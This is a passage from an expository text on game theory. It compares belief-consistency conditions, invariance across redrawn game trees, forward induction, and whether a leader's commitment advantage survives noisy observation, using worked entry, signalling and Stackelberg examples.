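Merotto and Wolitzky propose a more permissive rule. Players must share one system of conditional probabilities and apply Bayes' rule after every event that has positive probability under that system, including events off the equilibrium path. Immediately after a zero-probability event, they may form any belief, including that several mistakes had a common cause.

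In Merotto and Wolitzky's main example, three firms decide whether to invest. A firm that invests earns the number of investing firms minus 3/2, and a firm that stays out earns 0. Firms A and B choose at the same time, and firm C sees only B's choice. In equilibrium all three invest. If C sees that B has not invested, consistency requires C to remain certain that A has, so C invests and expects to earn 2 − 3/2 = 1/2. Merotto and Wolitzky find it reasonable for C to suspect instead that some shock has hit both A and B. If C thinks it less likely than not that A invested, C should stay out. Allowing this belief changes only how C responds when B unexpectedly does not invest, since all three firms invest in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

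We can also check the rule easily by giving each point in the tree a rank, which measures how surprising it would be to reach that point, and a probability relative to other points of the same rank. The start has rank 0. From any point that the player moving there thinks possible, a move with positive planned probability keeps the same rank, and a move with zero planned probability raises it. At each information set, the player considers only the points of lowest rank. In the two-move entry game, In and A after In both have rank 1, and B after In has a higher rank, so player 2 must believe that A was played. In the one-move game, A and B can both have rank 1 with any relative probabilities, so player 2 may hold any belief about which was played.

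Fudenberg and Tirole's rule and Watson's still allow some correlation that sequential equilibrium's consistency condition forbids. Merotto and Wolitzky change their example so that B can invest a little or a lot, and A and B both plan to stay out. C sees what A does and whether B invests, but not how much. Fudenberg and Tirole's rule lets C guess that B invested a little if A stayed out and a lot if A invested, even though B could not see A's choice. Watson's rule, plain consistency, allows this too, because it restricts only successive beliefs of a single player, and C's two guesses belong to different histories. The consistency condition requires the two guesses to be the same.

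The table compares the conditions in these examples.

| Belief after a surprise | Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium | Merotto and Wolitzky | Fudenberg and Tirole; Watson | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-move entry game: player 1 chose B | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Two-move entry game: player 1 chose B, despite planning A | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Coin toss: tails is more likely than heads | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out |
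| Investment: B stayed out, so A probably did too | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Investment: how much B invested depends on what A did | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out |

### Does consistency demand too much?

Critics of consistency mainly object that it treats all mistakes as independent without a clear reason. This objection is somewhat persuasive in the investment game, where two firms in the same market could easily suffer the same shock. It is weaker in a two-player game, because player 2 has only one opponent and can suspect a link only between two of player 1's own mistakes, or between a mistake and a move by chance.

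The two-move entry game is a case of the first kind. A player who has already departed from the plan by entering may be more likely to depart from it again. But B gives player 1 less than A whatever player 2 does. To justify R, player 2 must believe there is at least a 50% chance that player 1 would choose B after unexpectedly entering. That belief seems a poor reason to keep the Out equilibrium.

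In the coin-toss game, player 2 might suspect that player 1 peeked at the coin. If that is a real possibility, the tree should include it. Player 1 would then have a separate information set for each result, and could continue more often after tails than after heads without correlated mistakes. An analyst who leaves peeking out of the tree but lets player 2 believe it happened is analysing a different game from the one drawn.

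Kim, in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, argues that even the weak concept is too strict. Suppose a worker's output equals the worker's effort with probability 0.9999 and falls one unit short with probability 0.0001. The employer sees only the output. If the equilibrium effort is 10 and the output is 9, then under Bayes' rule the employer remains certain that the effort was 10, because an effort of 10 can produce an output of 9. Kim finds it more reasonable to conclude that the effort was 9. In Kim's view, the usual concepts are too strict in requiring Bayes' rule after very unlikely signals and too lenient in allowing any belief after impossible ones. Kim's alternative requires Bayes' rule only if the equilibrium move would produce the signal with a probability above some small threshold.

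Kim's intuition about the worker is sound, but it doesn't require giving up Bayes' rule. Suppose the employer thinks there is a probability d that the worker's effort was 9 instead of 10. After an output of 9, the probability that the effort was 9 is

0.9999d / (0.9999d + 0.0001(1 − d)).

This is exactly 1/2 when d is 0.0001, and about 0.91 when d is 0.001. So the employer should take shirking seriously as soon as it is about as likely as a faulty signal. The usual concepts give a different answer because they set the probability of a departure to zero while keeping the noise fixed. Where mistakes are about as common as noise, it would be better to include them in the model at a realistic rate. Kim also cites experiments in which people depart from Bayes' rule after rare events. This is a reason to doubt that the rule describes how people behave, but not that player 2 ought to follow it.

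The opposite objection, that weak conditions allow absurd beliefs, seems more serious for two-player games. The weak concept lets player 2 expect a player who plans A to play B, and lets her draw conclusions about a coin from the actions of someone who never saw it. An analyst can use such beliefs to deter player 1 from almost any move, so the predictions may depend more on the beliefs the analyst picks than on the game. Fudenberg and Tirole's rule and Watson's condition exclude both beliefs, and neither requires a sequence of slips.

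Milchtaich thinks even sequential equilibrium is too lenient. Players can sustain a convention about moves they actually make, but no convention covers beliefs at an information set that play never reaches, so choosing one belief over another may be arbitrary. His own concept, agnostic sequential equilibrium, requires each planned move to be optimal under every consistent belief. In the one-move entry game, this removes the Out equilibria, because R is a bad reply if player 1 chose A. But an agnostic equilibrium may not exist. There is none if staying out gives player 1 more than entering ever could, because play then never reaches player 2 and no single reply is best under both beliefs.

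Milchtaich adds that beliefs about past departures should fit the interests of the player who departed. Consistency does not require this. In both versions of the belief-dependent entry game, B is always worse for player 1 than A, so the belief that player 1 chose B is equally hard to defend in both. But consistency excludes that belief only when player 1 enters first and then chooses between A and B.

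## Why can redrawing the same game change the prediction?

In the one-move and two-move trees of the belief-dependent entry game, player 1 has the same options, player 2 has the same information, and both players have the same payoffs. Yet Out can be part of a sequential equilibrium in the one-move tree but cannot be part of even a subgame-perfect equilibrium in the two-move tree.

We can compare the trees by listing complete plans. In the two-move tree, player 1 has four: In then A, In then B, Out with a plan of A, and Out with a plan of B. Both plans that begin with Out give (2,2) whatever player 2 does, so we can merge them into one row:

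| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| A | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

This is the reduced normal form, the table left after we remove duplicate strategies and ignore the order of moves. The one-move tree has the same table. Nash equilibrium depends only on the table, so Out is a Nash equilibrium of both trees if player 2 plays R with probability at least 1/2. Subgame perfection also depends on where subgames begin, and only the two-move tree has one that begins after In.

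### The case for using only the table

*Beyond Normal Form Invariance* (Hammond, 2007) traces the idea that only the table matters to a 1928 article by John von Neumann. Von Neumann imagined players who each choose a complete plan in advance, without knowing the other's choice, and hand it to an umpire. Hammond accepts that the table is enough if an umpire holds the players to their plans. But such an umpire would also make player 2 carry out an empty threat to fight. The idea needs another defence if the players cannot commit themselves.

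In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens asked which equilibria are self-enforcing, meaning that players who expect the equilibrium have no reason to depart from it. Once player 1 has a belief about what player 2 will do, player 1 faces an ordinary one-person decision. For example, someone choosing between tea, coffee and nothing should end up with the same drink whether the waiter asks one question or two. Kohlberg and Mertens argued that if a change to the tree leaves all such decisions the same, it should not affect which equilibria are self-enforcing. This requirement is called invariance.

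A mathematical result about trees supports the argument. Man (2009), in *Forward Induction Equilibrium*, lists six changes that seem to make no strategic difference:

- merging two successive moves by the same player, or splitting one move in two
- reversing the order of two moves when neither player sees the other's
- adding a move that has no effect
- changing what a player remembers about her own earlier moves
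- replacing a simple lottery with its expected payoffs
- adding a lottery over existing strategies as a new option

If two finite trees with perfect recall have the same reduced normal form, a series of such changes turns one into the other. Thompson and Dalkey worked on this result in the 1950s, and Elmes and Reny later found a version in which no change makes a player forget. Man therefore challenges anyone who thinks the shape of the tree matters to say which of these changes matters.

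Kohlberg and Mertens contributed the last two changes on the list. Under the last one, a strategy counts as a duplicate even if it matches only a mixture of other strategies. Govindan and Wilson (2006) define invariance by this change and say that invariance excludes some effects of how a game is presented.

Invariance is a claim about which equilibria are self-enforcing. Kohlberg and Mertens did not claim that people would behave the same way in every version of a game tree.

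### A redundant option

Invariance has a surprising consequence in the outside-option game, a standard example that Man also uses. Player 1 chooses Out, which gives both players 2, or In. After In, player 1 chooses T or B, and player 2 chooses L or R without seeing which:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

This subgame has three equilibria. In the first, the players choose T and L, and player 1 gets 3. In the second, they choose B and R, and player 1 gets 1. In the third, player 1 plays T with probability 3/4, player 2 plays L with probability 1/4, and each has an expected payoff of 3/4. Player 1 should enter only if T and L would follow.

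Both refinements therefore accept Out. Player 1 can stay out while planning to play B after In, and player 2 can plan R and be certain of B if she sees In. Her belief matches player 1's plan, and that plan is a best reply to R. Splitting player 1's choice into two moves removed Out from the belief-dependent entry game, but it does not remove Out here.

Now suppose we give player 1 a third option after In. It is a lottery, X, that ends the game with payoffs of (2,2) with probability 3/4 and plays T with probability 1/4. Player 1 could already produce the same result by mixing Out and T in these proportions at the start, so X is redundant. Against L, it gives player 1 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25. Against R, it gives 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5. The subgame becomes:

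| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| X | 2.25, 1.75 | 1.5, 1.5 |

X gives player 1 more than B against either reply, so player 1 never plays B in an equilibrium of the subgame. L is then better than R for player 2, whether player 1 plays T or X, and player 1's best reply to L is T. The subgame's only equilibrium is therefore T with L. Player 1 gets 3 there, so player 1 enters, and Out is no longer subgame perfect. Any mixture of Out and T that plays T with a positive probability below 1/2 would have the same effect.

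The redundant option X matters because subgame perfection compares B only with other moves available after In. In the original subgame, the only other move is T, which is worse than B if player 2 plays R. Out is better than B against any reply, but player 1 has already given it up by playing In. Adding X gives player 1 a move in the subgame that is mostly Out, so B must also be compared with that move.

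A critic of invariance can answer Man's challenge here. Adding X makes no difference to a player 1 who enters on purpose, because that player could have stayed out, but it matters to one who enters by mistake. In the original tree, this player must choose T or B, and B is the sensible choice if player 2 plays R. With X available, the player can probably still get out. Adding X is therefore harmless only if entry is deliberate, and sequential equilibrium treats an unexpected entry as a mistake.

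### Forward induction

If we assume that player 1 does not enter by mistake, we can rule out the prediction of Out without adding anything to the tree. Suppose player 2 expected player 1 to stay out, and then sees In. Player 1 has given up a sure payoff of 2, and B would give at most 1, while T could give 3. Player 1 must therefore have chosen T, so player 2 should answer with L. Player 1 can foresee this and should enter.

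This kind of reasoning is called forward induction. A player treats an unexpected move as a deliberate choice and infers from it what the mover did unseen or will do next. Backward induction instead derives what rational players would do from some point on, regardless of how they got there.

Forward induction also eliminates the outcome Out in the one-move tree of the belief-dependent entry game. Player 1 gets at most 1 from B there but 2 from staying out, so if player 1 enters, player 2 should conclude that player 1 chose A. Both trees then lead to the same prediction.

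Backward and forward induction can conflict. In the outside-option game, B with R is an equilibrium of the subgame, because each player would lose by departing from it alone. If the subgame were the whole game, forward induction would give no reason to reject this equilibrium. Man accepts that we can't treat a subgame as a separate game, because the players may infer something about what will happen in it from how they reached it.

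This is less convincing when mistakes are more common. Player 2 gets 3 from R after B but only 1 from L after T, so L is optimal only if she thinks T is at least three times as likely as B. If people rarely enter on purpose and sometimes play B by mistake, she could reasonably play R. In the belief-dependent entry game, she only needs to think A is at least as likely as B, so forward induction is more robust there.

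### Why the solution may have to be a set

A natural way to apply invariance would be to accept only strategy pairs that are part of a sequential equilibrium in every tree with the same reduced normal form. Kohlberg and Mertens found a game in which no pair passes this test. Player 1 can Stop, which gives (1,−1), or continue and choose U or D while player 2 chooses L or R without seeing the choice:

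| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, −2 | −2, 2 |
| D | −2, 2 | 2, −2 |

After player 1 continues, the only equilibrium has both players choosing each move half the time. Player 1 therefore expects 0 from continuing, and stops.

Now suppose that, after continuing, player 1 can also choose a redundant lottery that picks Stop or U with equal probability. Player 1's expected payoff from the lottery is 1.5 against L and −0.5 against R. If player 2 still played L half the time, the lottery's expected payoff would be 0.5, more than that of U or D. In the new equilibrium of the subgame, player 2 plays L with probability 5/12, so the lottery and D both have an expected payoff of 1/3 for player 1. Player 1 still prefers to stop.

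The outcome is the same in both trees, but player 2 must plan to play L with probability 1/2 in one and 5/12 in the other. This difference doesn't affect player 1's choice, because Stop is optimal whenever the probability of L is between 1/4 and 3/4. Kohlberg and Mertens concluded that a solution should be a set of equilibria instead of a single one.

Their proposal, strategic stability, is also stricter about slips. Trembling-hand perfection needs only one pattern of slips that supports an equilibrium, whereas a stable set must have an equilibrium close to it for every pattern of sufficiently small slips. A stable set must also contain no smaller closed set with this property.

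We can apply this to the outside-option game by having player 1 choose among Out, T and B in a single move. Suppose slips into T are ten times as common as slips into B. Player 1 would never choose B on purpose, so after seeing entry, player 2 is at least 10/11 sure of T. She plays L, and player 1 therefore enters. The game with these slips has no equilibrium near Out, so the Out equilibria do not form a stable set. T with L remains an equilibrium under every pattern of small slips, because each player would lose by changing strategy.

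### Govindan and Wilson's theorem

Theorists first argued for forward induction through examples and disagreed about how to define it. *On Forward Induction* (Govindan and Wilson, 2009) defines it for any finite game tree with perfect recall. The definition starts from Reny's weakly sequential equilibrium, which requires consistent beliefs but allows a player to have a suboptimal plan at an information set that the player's own strategy rules out. Reny, and Man after him, interpret this part of the strategy as what others expect the player to do after deviating from it.

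A strategy is relevant for an outcome if it is an optimal reply in some weakly sequential equilibrium with that outcome. An outcome satisfies forward induction only if, in at least one such equilibrium, players rule out every irrelevant strategy at the information sets that relevant strategies can reach.

In the outside-option game, player 1 stays out in any weakly sequential equilibrium where player 2 plays L with probability at most 2/3. When that probability is exactly 2/3, T gives player 1 a payoff of 2, the same as Out, so T is relevant. B is not relevant because it gives at most 1. Player 2 must therefore believe that player 1 chose T if player 1 enters. L is then player 2's best reply, which rules out the equilibria in which player 1 stays out.

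Man explains why the definition has to cover all the equilibria with the same outcome. If it covered only the equilibrium Out with R, T would give player 1 a payoff of 0 and only Out would be relevant. The definition would then not restrict what player 2 believes after entry.

Relevance can rule out more than a simple comparison with the outside option can. In Larionov's entry game, player 1 gets 1.5 from staying out. If player 2 fights with probability f, player 1 gets 3 − 2f from P and 4 − 4f from U. U can give as much as 4, so comparing it with 1.5 doesn't rule it out. But Out is at least as good as P only when f is at least 3/4, and U then gives at most 1. P gives 1.5 at f = 3/4, so P is relevant and U is not. Player 2 should therefore expect P and yield, so the Out equilibrium fails.

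Splitting player 1's choice in two gives the same answer. After In, the players face this subgame:

| | Yield | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| U | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |

Its only equilibrium has each player choosing each move half the time. Player 1 therefore expects 2, which is more than 1.5, and enters. This harmless-looking change to the tree rules out player 2's suspicion of U, which seemed fairly sensible when we looked at it alone.

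Govindan and Wilson proved that this connection holds generally for two-player games with almost all payoffs. If an outcome violates forward induction, the game can be redrawn with the same reduced normal form so that no sequential equilibrium produces that outcome. The tree with the extra lottery X is such a redrawing of the outside-option game.

The theorem implies that, in these games, anyone who accepts both sequential equilibrium and invariance must also accept forward induction. The critic who thinks that X matters to a player who has entered by mistake can still reject forward induction, but only by giving up invariance.

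The theorem grew out of a conjecture by Hillas and Kohlberg that invariance and backward induction together imply forward induction. A working paper by Wilson and Govindan, also titled *On Forward Induction*, examined a version in which an outcome must survive the deletion of strategies that are inferior replies in every equilibrium that produces it. Subgame perfection or sequential equilibrium is enough for this in simple games, but the working paper's general theorems use quasi-perfect equilibrium.

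Zheng (2017), in *Strong Forward Induction*, points out that the definition can also let a player think a dominated strategy more likely than one that dominates it, and proposes a stronger version to prevent this. In Man's version, we repeat the test. After finding the equilibria that satisfy forward induction, we ask which strategies are relevant for those equilibria alone, and require players to think these much more likely than the others. Each round can rule out more, but it also assumes that the players share a more detailed understanding of the equilibrium, which Man does not claim is always reasonable.

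### What a public coin toss does

Gul and Pearce (1996), in *Forward Induction and Public Randomization*, argue that forward induction is much weaker than it looks. They object that players can usually observe some random event, such as the weather, and let their behaviour depend on it. In many games this gives player 1 a reason to enter other than sending a message.

For example, we can add a fair coin toss to the outside-option game. Both players see the coin after player 1 chooses In and before they make their other choices. Suppose they expect to play T with L after heads and B with R after tails. Both pairs are equilibria of the subgame, so neither player wants to depart from this plan. Player 1 expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 from entering, the same as from staying out.

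Player 1 can therefore stay out in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If player 1 enters, player 2 has no reason to conclude that T will follow, because a player 1 who was indifferent between Out and In might have chosen In and would play B after tails.

Gul and Pearce let player 1 enter with a small probability, say 1 in 1,000. Choosing In is then no longer a surprise, so player 2 has nothing to interpret by forward induction. The outcome is still almost always Out, and both players expect a payoff of 2 whether or not player 1 enters. This answers the objection that it may seem contrived for player 2 to explain a surprise by player 1's indifference instead of looking for a reason that makes player 1 better off.

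They prove both results for all finite stage games. In these games, play takes place in periods, everyone knows what happened in earlier periods, and players within a period choose without seeing each other's choices. With a public random signal at the start of each period, every subgame-perfect outcome is also the outcome of an equilibrium that passes a basic test of forward induction. For almost all payoffs, there is also an equilibrium with almost the same outcome that passes a much stricter test, because it leaves player 1 no unused move that could be profitable.

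The coin also stops the redundant lottery X from eliminating Out. If player 1 chooses X before the toss and player 2 follows the coin, X leads to Out with probability 3/4 and otherwise to T, which gives player 1 3 after heads and 0 after tails. Player 1's expected payoff from X is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 1.875, less than the 2 from following the coin, so Out remains subgame perfect. If player 1 could choose X after seeing the coin, X would rule out B again, but it would no longer be redundant, because no strategy in the original game lets player 1 see the coin and then leave.

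Forward induction works in the original game because the equilibria after In give player 1 a payoff of 3, 1 or 3/4, but never 2, so entering makes sense only if player 1 expects 3. The coin makes an expected payoff of 2 possible. Gul and Pearce note that other things can do the same, such as unrestricted talk between stages or a long repetition of the game.

Gul and Pearce's argument depends on timing, though. The signal has to come after player 1 enters and before player 1 chooses between T and B. If player 1 makes both choices at once, a later signal can't affect either choice. Gul and Pearce recognise that the stage structure is crucial, and their definition excludes a version of the game by Kohlberg and Mertens that combines player 1's two choices. So their objection is strong when a player enters first and decides what to do later, but weaker when entering already means choosing A or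 B, as in the one-move entry game. Even in a two-move game, both players need to know which event to watch and what each result means.

### Hidden quality and visible price

Economists often study players who make one hidden choice and one observed choice. For example, a seller may choose a product's quality, which buyers can't see, and its price, which they can. In the usual theory of signalling, chance determines the hidden fact. *Signaling Private Choices* (In and Wright, 2018) studies games in which the sender chooses it, and calls them endogenous signalling games. Its other examples of hidden choices include capacity, investment and private contracts.

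Such games usually have a great many equilibria, because the receiver can draw almost any conclusion from an unexpected signal. In and Wright propose accepting only solutions that survive a particular reordering of the sender's moves. *Signaling private choices* (In and Wright, 2010), an earlier conference version of their work, called this requirement Reordering Invariance and recommended it as powerful and fairly easy to apply.

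A small example shows how reordering helps. A seller chooses good or bad quality and a price of 4 or 2. The buyer, player 2, values a good product at 5 and a bad one at 3, and sees only the price. Good quality costs the seller 3 and bad quality costs nothing. The seller also supplies a regular customer, who inspects the product and buys it at the same price only if it is good. The payoffs, with the seller's first, are:

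| Price and quality | Buy | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 4, good | 5, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4, bad | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |
| 2, good | 1, 3 | −1, 0 |
| 2, bad | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

At a price of 4, the regular customer pays more than good quality costs, so the seller earns 1 more from good quality than from bad, whatever the buyer does. At a price of 2, the seller earns 1 less from good quality.

First suppose the seller chooses price and quality together. In one sequential equilibrium, the seller offers good quality at 4 and the buyer buys. In another, the seller offers bad quality at 2. The buyer buys at 2 but would refuse at 4, believing that a product at that price must be bad. The seller gets 2 and would get only 1 by offering good quality at 4. The buyer's belief is consistent because any belief about an unexpected price is consistent when the seller moves only once.

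In the redrawn game, the seller announces the price first and then chooses the quality. The buyer still sees only the price, and the reduced normal form is the same, but each price now starts its own subgame. After a price of 4, the seller chooses good quality and the buyer buys, which gives the seller 5. After a price of 2, the seller chooses bad quality and the buyer buys, which gives the seller 2. The seller therefore sets a price of 4. Subgame perfection alone now rules out the low-price equilibrium.

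The reordering changes the prediction because the buyer now has to ask which quality the seller would choose at the price they see. That question is reasonable even if the seller actually chose both at once. A seller who set a price of 4 and then thought about quality would choose good quality. Comparing payoffs with an outside option wouldn't rule out bad quality here, since bad quality at 4 could give the seller 4, more than the 2 from the low-price equilibrium.

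Reordering the moves does not always give a single prediction. If good quality were worth its cost only when the buyer bought, the subgame after a price of 4 could have two equilibria, one with good quality and a purchase and one with bad quality and a refusal. The low-price equilibrium might then survive.

In and Wright also show that, in a class of these games, a hidden choice can keep some of the commitment value it would have if others could see it, and that the sender exaggerates the observed signal. Monetary policy, one of their applications, provides an illustration. Suppose a central bank announces an inflation target a and then chooses inflation x, both in per cent. The public hears the target and forms an expectation e without seeing x. The public wants to be right, and the bank's payoff is

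2(x − e) − x²/2 − (x − a)²/2.

The bank gains from surprising the public with high inflation, dislikes inflation itself, and loses payoff if it misses its target. Once it has announced a target a, its best choice of inflation is x = 1 + a/2. The public expects this, so there is no surprise, and the bank's payoff is −(1 + a²/4), which is highest at a = 0. The bank therefore announces 0 and chooses inflation of 1.

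If missing the target carried no penalty, the public would ignore the announcement and the bank would choose inflation of 2. If the bank could bind itself, it would choose 0. The announcement therefore moves inflation part of the way from 2 to 0. The bank announces a target below the inflation it will choose, and the public knows this.

Without the reordering, other predictions are possible. The bank might announce 2 and choose 2 because the public would expect inflation of 3 after any other announcement. But if the bank announced 0, it would have no reason to choose 3, whatever the public expected.

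### When the order of hidden moves matters

In these examples, splitting or reordering one player's moves helps to find the sensible equilibrium. Invariance also implies that the order of moves by different players is irrelevant if neither sees what the other does. Hammond disagrees, using a game called Battle of the Sexes:

| | b | s |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| S | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The game has two equilibria without randomising, B with b and S with s, and a mixed one that gives each player an expected payoff of 2/3. Experiments suggest that the player who moves first does better, even though the other player can't see the move. The payoff table is the same whoever moves first, so no theory that uses only the table can explain this advantage.

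Hammond argues that the prediction changes because players imagine a conversation. Suppose player 1 moves first and could speak to player 2 before player 2 moves. Player 1 would say "I have played B", and player 2 would play b. Since both players can work out what player 1 would say, they don't need to talk. If player 2 moved first, the same reasoning would lead to S with s.

The imagined message is believable because player 1 has no reason to lie. If player 1 had played S but said B, player 2 would play b, and player 1 would get 0 instead of the 1 from telling the truth.

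Hammond generalizes this into a theory of games in which player 1 moves first and player 2 moves second without seeing player 1's move. Player 1 may suggest any Nash equilibrium. If exactly one is best for player 1, Hammond predicts that the players will choose it. The theory makes no prediction if two tie for best, for instance when both players get 1 from choosing the same side and 0 otherwise.

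Moving first in secret is worse than moving first in public. In a case of a model that Hammond uses, two firms choose quantities, and each firm's profit is 3q − qr/2 − q²/2, where q is its own quantity and r is its rival's. If firm 2 could see firm 1's quantity, firm 1 would choose 3, firm 2 would answer with 1.5, and firm 1 would earn 2.25. If the quantity is hidden, firm 1 might claim to have chosen 3. But if firm 2 believed this and chose 1.5, firm 1 would earn more by choosing a quantity of 2.25, so firm 2 should not believe it. In the only Nash equilibrium of the game with the hidden quantity, both firms choose 2, and firm 1 earns 2.

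Secrecy can also help the first mover. In another of Hammond's examples, two players choose heads, tails or edge. If both choose edge, each gets 1, and if only one does, both get 0. Otherwise they play matching pennies for a prize of 4, which player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they don't. If player 2 could see player 1's choice, player 1 would choose edge and get 1. When the choice is hidden, both can choose heads or tails with equal probability, and player 1 gets 2 on average.

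Hammond's theory explains how players might choose between B with b and S with s. It doesn't refute Kohlberg and Mertens, since both pairs can be self-enforcing. The order of moves gives the players a shared reason to expect one equilibrium, much as the coin did in Gul and Pearce's argument. This is a good reason to keep the tree when predicting behaviour, but a weaker reason to accept a strange belief about a single player who has split one decision into two.

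The order may also matter because player 2 might see the first move. Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge*, study two-player games in which the players are uncertain whether the first move will be seen, and uncertain about each other's beliefs about this. Suppose that in Battle of the Sexes player 2 sees player 1's move with probability q and otherwise plays s. Player 1 gets 1 from S and an expected 2q from B, because player 2 plays b after seeing B. B is therefore better if q is more than 1/2. If player 2 moved first, the same chance of being seen would favour S with s instead.

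## What happens when the first move is seen through noise?

A player who moves first can gain by committing to a move that would be a mistake if the other player could not see it. In the duopoly of the previous section, firm 1 earned 2.25 when firm 2 could see its quantity and 2 when firm 2 could not. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise in the second player's view of the first move eliminates this advantage.

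Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this conclusion in the laboratory with a small game. Player 1, the leader, chooses S or C, and player 2, the follower, then does the same. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.8, 2.4 | 1.6, 0.8 |
| Leader plays C | 6.4, 3.2 | 3.2, 4.8 |

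S stands for Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed markets with a leading firm in 1934, and C for Augustin Cournot, who modelled firms that choose their quantities simultaneously. The follower always gains 1.6 by matching the leader's move. The leader gains 1.6 by playing C instead of S if the follower's reply stays the same.

If the follower sees nothing, her reply cannot depend on the leader's move. The leader therefore plays C, and C,C is the only Nash equilibrium. If she sees the move exactly, a subgame starts after each move and she matches it. The leader then gets 4.8 from S and 3.2 from C, so subgame perfection selects S,S. It rejects C,C, which is a Nash equilibrium only through the follower's empty threat to play C whatever she sees.

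### How a small error rescues the threat

Now suppose the follower sees only a signal, s or c, which is wrong with a small probability e whichever move the leader made.

If the leader is certain to play S, Bayes' rule makes the follower certain of S after either signal. She treats the signal c as an error and plays S. The leader could then switch to C and get 6.4, so this is not an equilibrium. If the leader is certain to play C, the follower treats the signal s as an error and plays C after both signals. The leader would get only 1.6 from switching to S, so C,C is an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises, even if the signal is wrong once in a million times.

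The argument works for any two-stage game in which the follower has a single best reply to each move and every signal can occur after every move. In an equilibrium where neither player randomises, the follower already knows what the leader does, so she gives the same reply to every signal. The leader cannot influence that reply and must therefore choose a best reply to it, as in the game where the follower sees nothing.

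Neither refinement restores S,S. As with the lamp in the card game, every signal can follow every move, so every Nash equilibrium is both subgame perfect and sequential. C,C is also trembling-hand perfect, since each player strictly loses by deviating from it.

With perfect observation, the follower would have to carry out her threat to play C even though she knew the leader had played S. With noise, she plays C after the signal s because she believes the leader played C.

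### An equilibrium close to S,S

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. One such equilibrium is close to (S,S) when the noise is small.

To find it, let x be the probability that the leader plays S. The follower gains the same amount from matching either move, so she plays whichever move she thinks more likely. After signal c, the two explanations have these probabilities:

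- The leader played S and the signal was wrong: xe.
- The leader played C and the signal was right: (1 − x)(1 − e).

They are equal when x = 1 − e, and the follower is then willing to randomise after seeing c. After seeing s, she is confident that the leader chose S, so she plays S.

Let b be the probability that she plays S after c. If the leader plays S, the follower plays S with probability 1 − e + eb. If the leader plays C, she does so with probability e + (1 − e)b. A reply of S instead of C is worth 3.2 to the leader, and playing C is worth an extra 1.6. The leader is therefore indifferent when

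3.2 × (1 − 2e)(1 − b) = 1.6,

which gives b = (1 − 4e)/(2 − 4e).

So the leader plays S with probability 1 − e, and the follower plays S after s and randomises after c. The table shows what happens as the error rate falls:

| Error rate e | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after c | Probability of S,S | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.844 | 4.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.985 | 4.78 |
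| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.499 | 0.998 | 4.80 |

As e goes to 0, b approaches 1/2, so the follower's behaviour after c does not converge to matching. This hardly affects the outcome because c becomes rare. The probability of S,S is (1 − e)(1 − e + eb), which tends to 1.

In the remaining equilibrium, the leader plays S with probability e. The follower plays C after seeing c, and plays S with probability 1/(2 − 4e) after seeing s. The outcome tends to C,C as e approaches 0.

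Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria for the payoffs in Bagwell's original example, which lead to the same conditions. When the signal is 99 per cent accurate, there are exactly these three equilibria. The two that involve randomising exist only if the accuracy is at least 75 per cent. Below that, the signal responds too weakly to the leader's move, so the leader would do better to play C even if the follower matched every signal.

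Van Damme and Hurkens also gave a reason to expect the equilibrium near S,S. They combined John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of how players select among equilibria with a later theory by Harsanyi alone, and found that the combination selects this equilibrium. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) proved a more general result for two-stage games with any number of players in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*. For almost all payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with small noise.

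Still, the leader in this equilibrium is indifferent between S and C, so they have no reason to play S with probability exactly 1 − e. We can instead read this probability as the follower's uncertainty about the leader, but then she has to be uncertain by exactly the right amount. C,C is more robust because both players still want to play C after a small disturbance. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, report that Jörg Oechssler and Karl Schlag tried a range of learning and evolutionary processes on Bagwell's example, and almost all led to C,C.

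The leader's advantage can therefore survive noise. An outcome close to S,S remains possible, but subgame perfection no longer gives a reason to prefer it to C,C.

### The direction of the errors

Bagwell's result assumes that the same signals can follow every move. If errors can occur after only one of the moves, the prediction depends on which move that is.

Suppose the signal is wrong with probability e after C but never wrong after S. A follower who sees c then knows that the leader played C, so a subgame starts there and she plays C. If she expects S, she plays S after s. The leader gets 4.8 from playing S. If he plays C, he gets 3.2 when the signal is right and 6.4 when it is wrong, an average of 3.2 + 3.2e. S is better for him whenever e is below 1/2, so S,S remains an equilibrium outcome in pure strategies.

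C,C is also an equilibrium. If the follower expects C, she can still dismiss the signal s as an error and play C, so the leader cannot gain by playing S.

Suppose the signal can be wrong after S but never after C. A follower who expects S will dismiss a c as an error, so the leader would switch to C, and S,S is not an equilibrium. The signal s now occurs only after S, so a subgame starts there, and subgame perfection requires the follower to play S in it. If she plays C after c, the leader gets 4.8 − 3.2e from S and 3.2 from C, and so does better with S when e is below 1/2. C,C is then still a Nash equilibrium, since the follower could threaten to play C after s, but this threat is again empty, so C,C is not subgame perfect.

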